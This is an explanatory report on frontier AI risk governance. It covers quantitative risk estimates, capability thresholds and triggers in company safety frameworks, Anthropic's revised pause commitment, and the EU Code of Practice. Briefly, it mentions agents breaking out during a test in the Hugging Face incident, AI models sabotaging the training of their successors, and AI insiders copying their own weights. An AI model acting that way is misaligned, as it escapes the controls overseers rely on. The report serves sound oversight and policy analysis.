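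*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state institutions. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine security experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. This took too much time to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and estimate the factors.

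With the AI models of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values that raise an average.

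In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Ordinary disagreements can account for much of such a gap, since halving three of the factors divides the total by eight. In the tolerance calculation, a tenfold difference in R can change the requirement from 95% to 99.5%.

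The human experts were also inconsistent. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Some gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's view, as one might expect, but others hardly did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which factor they disagree with.

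*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, whereas estimates of biological weapons risk rely more on reasoning about attacks that have never happened.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if developers and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with measures described in the study as pragmatic, the experts put the probability above 5% for all 24.

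A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, which happens to match the first estimate of R above. If a risk started at 10% and stayed above 5%, the measures prevented at most about half of the expected events, far short of 95%. The comparison is rough because the experts judged AI as a whole rather than one developer's model, and because carrying on as usual already includes some safeguards.

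The EU Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what counts as state of the art. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. A company can update such a network after a test or an incident, but larger networks require more probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate accurately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method that uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities and requires assessors to document their evidence and assumptions.

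### Whether such estimates are possible

Estimates of this kind began in industries whose failures were better understood. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller events, such as component failures. As Jackson and colleagues explain, this approach assumes that engineers can broadly identify the ways a system can fail, so it suits general-purpose models as poorly as integrity levels do.

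*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that people may be unable even to list all the possible harms from frontier AI, since nobody has yet imagined many of them. This goes beyond the uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. If this is right, larger surveys and better statistics would not make a figure such as 0.02 meaningful.

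The usual reply is that developers make the same judgement whether or not they write down a number. Koessler and colleagues observe that any company necessarily accepts some risk when it releases a model. Campos and colleagues add that developers set a tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a form most outsiders can't read. If a company would accept no more than 0.001 severe events a year and releases a model with safeguards that stop 95% of them, it has assumed that R is no higher than 0.02, even if its policy describes the remaining risk only as "low". Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, while people can check a forecast of ten times more against later figures.

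This reply shows that the judgement is unavoidable, but not that anyone can make it well. Later figures are a good check on estimates for ransomware, which happens every year, but a poor one on estimates for rare catastrophes. Even without safeguards, the chance of no event in ten years would be 82% if R were 0.02 and 37% if it were 0.1, so a decade without one would not settle which estimate was right.

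Numbers can also make decisions worse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical estimates can create a false sense of precision, and Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A developer that wanted to avoid building 99% safeguards could argue that R is 0.02 rather than 0.1, and outsiders would struggle to refute it.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which they can assess more reliably. Risk estimates would gain more weight if they improved.

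This seems reasonable, especially if companies also publish a range for R and their reasons for it. Even a wide range can settle some decisions. If R could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2, safeguards that stop 99.5% of events meet the tolerance for every value in that range, and safeguards that stop 40% meet it for none. Between 50% and 99.5%, whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on the true value of R, which nobody knows, so the company has to improve them, hold the model back or openly accept that it may exceed its tolerance.

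## How company frameworks use thresholds and triggers

Frontier developers already base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and set these out in their frontier safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous capability, such as exploiting flaws in software, and sets the threshold at the level where its usual safeguards would no longer be enough. It evaluates its models against this threshold, and if a model reaches it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether development or release can continue.

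A framework also needs triggers, which determine when the company evaluates a model. Without them, a model could cross a threshold in March and not be tested until June.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating.

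| Part of the framework | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting flaws in software |
| Threshold | Given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems, with no human directing each step |
| Evaluation | An assessment that Astra might reach the level, followed by more tests |
| Required safeguards | Stronger protection during development as well as before release |
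| Decision | Release on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards before it had confirmed the rating. Its steps included the training pause, the alignment evaluation before internal use and the refusal of most cyberattack requests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Much of this work was also a response to the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the threshold.

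OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical in August, when release was only weeks away, so the requirement for stronger safeguards during development applied to little of the model's development. A company can avoid this only by predicting the rating early and applying the safeguards before it has proof.

OpenAI also had to interpret the threshold, because "many" and "well-protected" have no fixed meaning and no single test measures them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not settle the question, since OpenAI suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data. Careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model meets the threshold if it breaks into some well-protected systems and fails on others. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, but it was judging a model it wanted to release.

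OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. Constantin reported the rewrite on 18 August, between the first warning and the rating, and no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that does this work, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### What starts an assessment and who decides

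OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage, which makes each move a decision gate. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards, and considers whether the safeguards are sufficient for the access the model is about to get. It has also begun to use safety cases.

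OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the group sees. But the reviews can stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third threshold applies to AI systems that have enough access and ability to sabotage important work, such as the training of their own successors. The fourth applies to AI that automates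 research or dramatically speeds it up.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans and makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models, plus any internal model that poses significantly more risk in sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, those doing large-scale research with full autonomy.

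Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A finding that an internal model is significantly riskier also requires an analysis, which Anthropic must publish within 30 days. All of these rules concern models in use, so they mostly don't cover models still in training.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

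Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) examined the company's 2025 framework and four others. The framework gives responsibility to groups such as the Google AGI Safety Council and focuses on a preselected list of risks.

Google's evaluators try to give a model suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that they test something close to the systems people will build with it. In the invented example, testing this way in June might have revealed what the coding agent could do in July, but only if the evaluators had thought to let it direct helper agents. Google DeepMind already conducted safety reviews before external launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

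### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research in November 2026, though the case was less clear than Astra's. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase.

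Twice the rate of progress means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. The distinction is sensible, but it narrowed the threshold just as the company was approaching it. Anthropic does at least publish a log of changes with its reasons, where it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

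The measured acceleration was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put it below a factor of 2, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

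METR also estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval includes a factor of 2, so the data are compatible with the threshold having been crossed or not. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it probably had been, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

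On 9 November, Anthropic concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

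Relying on expectations has an advantage over relying on benchmarks, which measure finished models and so reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

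The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when the threshold is met. Instead, it lists work the company plans to do, including ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the logs for threats. The company also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, for the filters that block help with biological weapons.

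The most definite consequence is external review. If a Risk Report covers a model beyond this threshold and the public version omits important evidence, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

### Compute, dates, capability and access

Companies can tie an assessment to training compute, a date, a capability or a change in access. Each trigger would work differently for the coding agent, which became more capable in July because engineers gave it new scaffolding.

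| Trigger | Example | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Anthropic's 2024 rule: reassess after a fourfold rise in effective compute | The developer can plan for it before training | New scaffolding and tools |
| Date | Anthropic's Risk Report every three to six months | It applies even if nobody has noticed a change | Changes between dates |
| Capability | Analysis of a significantly more capable model | It follows the source of the danger | Abilities that nobody has tested |
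| Access | OpenAI's review before internal use | It comes before the new exposure | Growing ability with the same access |

When a company schedules assessments by date, the interval between them matters a great deal if models improve quickly. One common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. If the best model at one assessment could handle a four-hour task, the best model at an assessment six months later could handle a task of more than 11 hours.

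The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which would make the factor 2.7. With an interval of three months and a doubling time of four, it would be 1.7. The information in Anthropic's Risk Reports can also be up to 30 days old at publication. Just before the next report is due, a reader could be relying on information about seven months old, and task length could have grown 3.4 times. These figures indicate how outdated an assessment can become, but they don't measure risk directly, since a model that works for longer isn't necessarily more dangerous.

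More frequent assessments can be less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation every three months, and the company once finished three days late because staff were still improving their methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval is reasonable when models change slowly, but becomes less so as the doubling time falls.

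**Compute.** Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic also had to reassess after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Faster progress therefore led to earlier reassessment. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, effective compute quadruples in about 7.6 months. At an 81-fold yearly gain, it takes 3.8 months. With a fixed six-month interval, effective compute would grow threefold between assessments in the first case and ninefold in the second.

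Raw computing power would be much easier to measure, but it would not have shown the recent acceleration, which METR was confident was not caused by faster growth in training compute. Effective compute would also account for better algorithms, but the developer has to estimate their effect. Neither measure would have reflected the coding agent's new scaffolding.

A capability trigger is partly circular because the company has to test a model before it can know that the model has the capability. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing an internal model starts when the company determines that the model is riskier, so a slow determination also delays the analysis. If METR's less favourable reading is right and the models crossed the research threshold by 15 July, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it, and the length of tasks that models can complete would have doubled in that time.

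Some companies use early tests that take little effort to decide when to run more demanding ones. Microsoft looks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and does a deeper assessment if it finds them. This makes it easier to test often, but the early tests still have to cover the right capability.

Access triggers are the easiest to recognise, because someone has to grant a model new permissions or let new people use it. Anthropic added one on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that such waits generally last 60 to 90 days.

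An access trigger works only if the company knows what access a model has. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke out during a test, so a review before internal deployment would have come too late. Developers can cover such gaps by combining triggers, as the EU Code of Practice does with its trigger points. For the coding agent, the best trigger would probably have been a rule requiring a fresh test whenever it gained new tools, with a scheduled test date as a backup in case nobody applied the rule.

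### What frameworks and standards can take from each other

Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51. They also drew on ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

Company frameworks are more specific about frontier AI than general risk-management standards are. They list the risks to assess and set thresholds for them, and some include triggers for deeper testing, channels for reporting serious incidents, and tests by outside organisations. The general standards have little or nothing on these points. The frameworks can also lead to clearer decisions. Meta's framework links its risk thresholds to three options: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 allows a much wider range of responses, including further analysis or no action.

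The standards are stronger than company frameworks on the reasoning behind a decision. An organisation that follows them has to define risk, explain its criteria and connect its findings to the likelihood and severity of harm. It also looks for new kinds of risk and records the limits of its knowledge. Most company frameworks start from a fixed list of risks and rely heavily on model evaluations, and they rarely explain how a test score translates into a level of risk.

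As a result, outsiders can't compare the thresholds. OpenAI uses "Critical" in more than one area, but a Critical rating for cybersecurity may not involve the same probability and severity of harm as one for biology. Two companies may also set different thresholds for the same danger, so a regulator that required "High" safeguards from everyone would be requiring different levels of safety from different companies.

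ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only if it systematically examines how the differences could affect the hazards. This rule, if applied to AI models, would have required Anthropic to look for abilities in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 might be ahead of Opus 5.5 before relying on evidence from Opus 5.5 to clear it. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether companies examine such differences.

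Guide 51 has the organisation evaluate risk twice, first to choose its safeguards and again afterwards to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Microsoft's framework separates these two decisions, but most frameworks don't. Without the second evaluation, a company might install every safeguard on its list and release the model without checking whether the safeguards were enough.

Standards also distinguish the managers accountable for a risk from the people who oversee them, and call for adequate staff and money. Company frameworks usually name someone responsible, but most are vague about resources. On the other hand, Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, while ISO reviews its standards only about every five years.

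### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

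| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, but Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The best scores for analysis were much lower, which suggests that no company has a good method for others to copy.

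Most companies scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also criticise the use of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. With this wording, outsiders can't predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

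The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short policy could score worse than a careless one with a long policy. They also reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement.

The criteria also come from the framework by Campos and colleagues discussed above, and Campos and several colleagues at SaferAI worked on both documents. A company that deliberately relies on capability thresholds, because it doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, would lose marks for having no numerical risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues consider relying on capability thresholds for this reason defensible. The scores are therefore best read as measures of how closely each company follows one particular proposal. Comparisons between companies are more reliable than the absolute percentages, since all 12 were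 scored on the same criteria.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The study predates the largest change to the highest-scoring framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. However, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small.

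Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February with version 3.0, which makes the whole commitment depend on what competitors do. Anthropic mainly argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

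It also found that listing the controls future models would need was too rigid. Version 3.0 and later versions instead call for a strong argument that the risk is low, and let the developer decide how to make that argument. The commitments in version 3.4 cover three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a model beyond the research threshold, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
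| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments leave out the most worrying case, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. They also may not apply if Anthropic can't tell how advanced or careful its competitors are, which it expects to happen often.

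*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that Anthropic's new policy abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't show that the risk is under control. Another is that Anthropic has written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied with examples of costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively.

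Stelling and colleagues had identified a related danger before the change, which is that companies that measure their risk against each other can all lower their standards together without any one of them falling behind. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve arguments of this kind, which gives some protection, but both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company would do little to reduce the total risk if its competitors continued at full speed, and might increase it. But the old commitment also gave the company a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time. The new policy is meant to keep up this pressure through public goals, such as the one for finding jailbreaks. Missing a goal would be embarrassing, but under the old policy a missing safeguard could have stopped a training run.

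The November declaration made the question practical. The commitment to delay, listed in the table's first row, applies only if no competitor will soon reach the same threshold. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so whether the commitment applies could depend on whether that date counts as "soon."

Anthropic has since delayed a training run voluntarily. Its policy has stated since April that it may pause in any circumstances, and on 30 November it announced that it had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing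 to delay this run even though its policy would have allowed it to start on time.

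## The EU Code of Practice, from planning to incident reports

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed an EU code whose Safety and Security chapter overlaps with much of their own frameworks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk process that runs from early development until a model leaves the market. The process has deadlines that a company can't change by itself, and a regulator receives the main documents.

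### Legal position

The Code builds on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 55 of the Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk roughly means that a model's advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above it.

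Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines.

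Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

### The Framework and the trigger points

The invented company from earlier pre-trains a base model from January to April and turns it into an assistant, a coding agent and a cybersecurity model in May. If it releases the assistant in the EU on 16 August, it can't rely on tests of the assistant alone, because under the Code, versions fine-tuned for different purposes can count as one model, and the assessment covers all the versions that together create the risk.

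| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Set by the AI Act |
| 1 March | The company approves its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 March | The AI Office gets access to the Framework | Five business days after approval |
| March to August | Lighter evaluations | At trigger points that the company has chosen |
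| Before 16 August | Full risk assessment and decision | Before release |
| 16 August | The AI Office gets the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| 18 October | The company releases a retrained assistant | New full assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market |
| 18 April | The AI Office gets the next updated report | Six months after the last one, for the company's most capable models |
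| 16 August | The company reviews its Framework | 12 months after release, or earlier if there is reason to doubt the Framework |

The Framework is the company's plan for managing systemic risk. It describes the trigger points, the criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards for each risk level and the people responsible. A company with earlier models usually has a Framework already and only needs to update it. For a new signatory, the deadline can fall after training has started, as it does here. The Code allows development to continue only if the risks are acceptable, but it has no separate approval step before pre-training.

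At each trigger point, the company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the Code's full standard of rigour. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, user access, or affordances (such as the tools a model can use). The company chooses among them and justifies its choice in the Framework.

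Suppose the company chooses four trigger points for testing: every threefold increase in training compute, the start of internal use, the addition of any new tools, and a fixed date every three months. It will then test the base model during pre-training, the coding agent before staff use it in June, and the agent again when engineers add the new scaffolding in July. The Code requires trigger points to be "appropriate", so the AI Office could object if the company chose compute alone, but probably only after reading the Framework closely.

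If the results are worrying, the company must deepen its assessment or carry out the full one. Otherwise, it must carry out the full assessment only before release and when later events undermine the earlier reasoning. The coding agent could therefore work inside the company from June to August with only the lighter tests done. OpenAI has a more definite rule for internal use, which requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation first.

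### The full assessment

The full assessment starts with a list of risks. Four are always on it:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and develop scenarios for each risk it finds. This goes further than most company frameworks, which use fixed lists of risks.

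The signatory then analyses each risk by gathering information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident data and expert opinion, evaluating the model, working out how it could cause harm, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate", so signatories can comply whichever side they take in the dispute over quantifying risk.

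The Code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must give the model the scaffolding and tools it is likely to have in use. If the company is considering selling the coding agent with helper agents, it must test the agent with them. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches early and can't find any, or the model is similar enough to one already assessed as safe.

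Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty business days before GPT-6 Astra's release was 6 August, which is also the date of the newest material in its training data. Evaluators who wanted the full period would have had to start on a version that was still in training. The Code lets a company reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, but the company has to show that the last weeks of training changed nothing important.

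### Risk tiers and the duty to forecast

The company defines risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These resemble the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The Code requires tiers for the four listed risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

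In the Framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. Suppose the next cyber tier is breaking into 60% of a set of test systems without human help. In March, the company's best existing model breaks into 20%, and scores have been rising by 4 to 8 percentage points a month. At that rate, the remaining 40 points would take five to ten months, so the company forecasts reaching the tier between August and January. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties along with the dates, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other providers.

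With a forecast like this, the company knows in March that its August release may need stronger safeguards, which is far more notice than OpenAI gave for Astra. New scaffolding could still bring the date forward.

The company also has to add a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If the coding agent breaks into 52% of the test systems in July, its score is below the tier. But if earlier scaffolding changes raised scores by 10 points, a 10-point margin puts the agent above the tier, and the company has to apply the stronger safeguards.

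A company may continue only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon be too high, it must take appropriate measures before going ahead. These include withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment.

This is a decision gate, but the company both sets the tiers and decides whether the model is safe enough to pass. Campos and colleagues wanted regulators to set the risk tolerance. Under the Code, two companies could follow every step and accept very different levels of risk, as long as each justified its criteria.

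### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and compares the risk with and without safeguards. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see some of what the model did as well as its scores.

The Code also requires the company to list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In this case, the company might write that it assumes the coding agent works unsupervised for no more than an hour. If engineers later remove that limit, the company has to update the report.

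The AI Office doesn't approve the report before release, and may receive it on the same day. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The model could therefore be in use for three weeks before the office sees the test results.

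The office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Signatories publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Some have published related documents, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they wrote these under their own policies. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the unredacted Model Reports meet the Code.

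### Required results and named methods

The Code mixes required results with named methods.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Written criteria with reasons, and measurable tiers for the four listed risks | Where to set the tiers and how much risk to accept |
| Evaluations | Open-ended testing, strong efforts to draw out abilities, and usually outside evaluators | The particular tests |
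| Safety mitigations | Enough robustness against jailbreaks and other attacks | The techniques, with eight kinds listed as examples |
| Security | Protection against stated attackers, using listed measures such as multi-factor authentication | Alternatives that achieve the same objective |
| Serious incidents | Contents and deadlines of reports | Most of the methods for finding incidents |

The Code's security requirements come closest to a prescriptive standard. A company must first state which attackers it wants to stop, including insiders and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders can be AI models, so the listed measures include sandboxes that stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as IEC 61508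 allows developers to replace some techniques.

The Code does not require this protection for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little.

For many other tasks, Samwald and colleagues require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". They define best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. A company can't defend an outdated test by saying its competitors use it too. It may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk, and it must record why it chose its methods.

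This wording lets the requirement become stricter without a new edition of the Code, which would not be possible if the rule named a single test such as ExploitBench. But a company may not know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in risk modelling, so a company and the AI Office could disagree about it in good faith.

### Models similar to one already assessed

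The Code reduces the work for a model that is similar to a safe one. The comparison starts with a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions under the Code:

1. It has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes if the company built the model itself.
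3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The second option in the first condition is generous, because an older model can qualify without ever having gone through the Code's assessment.

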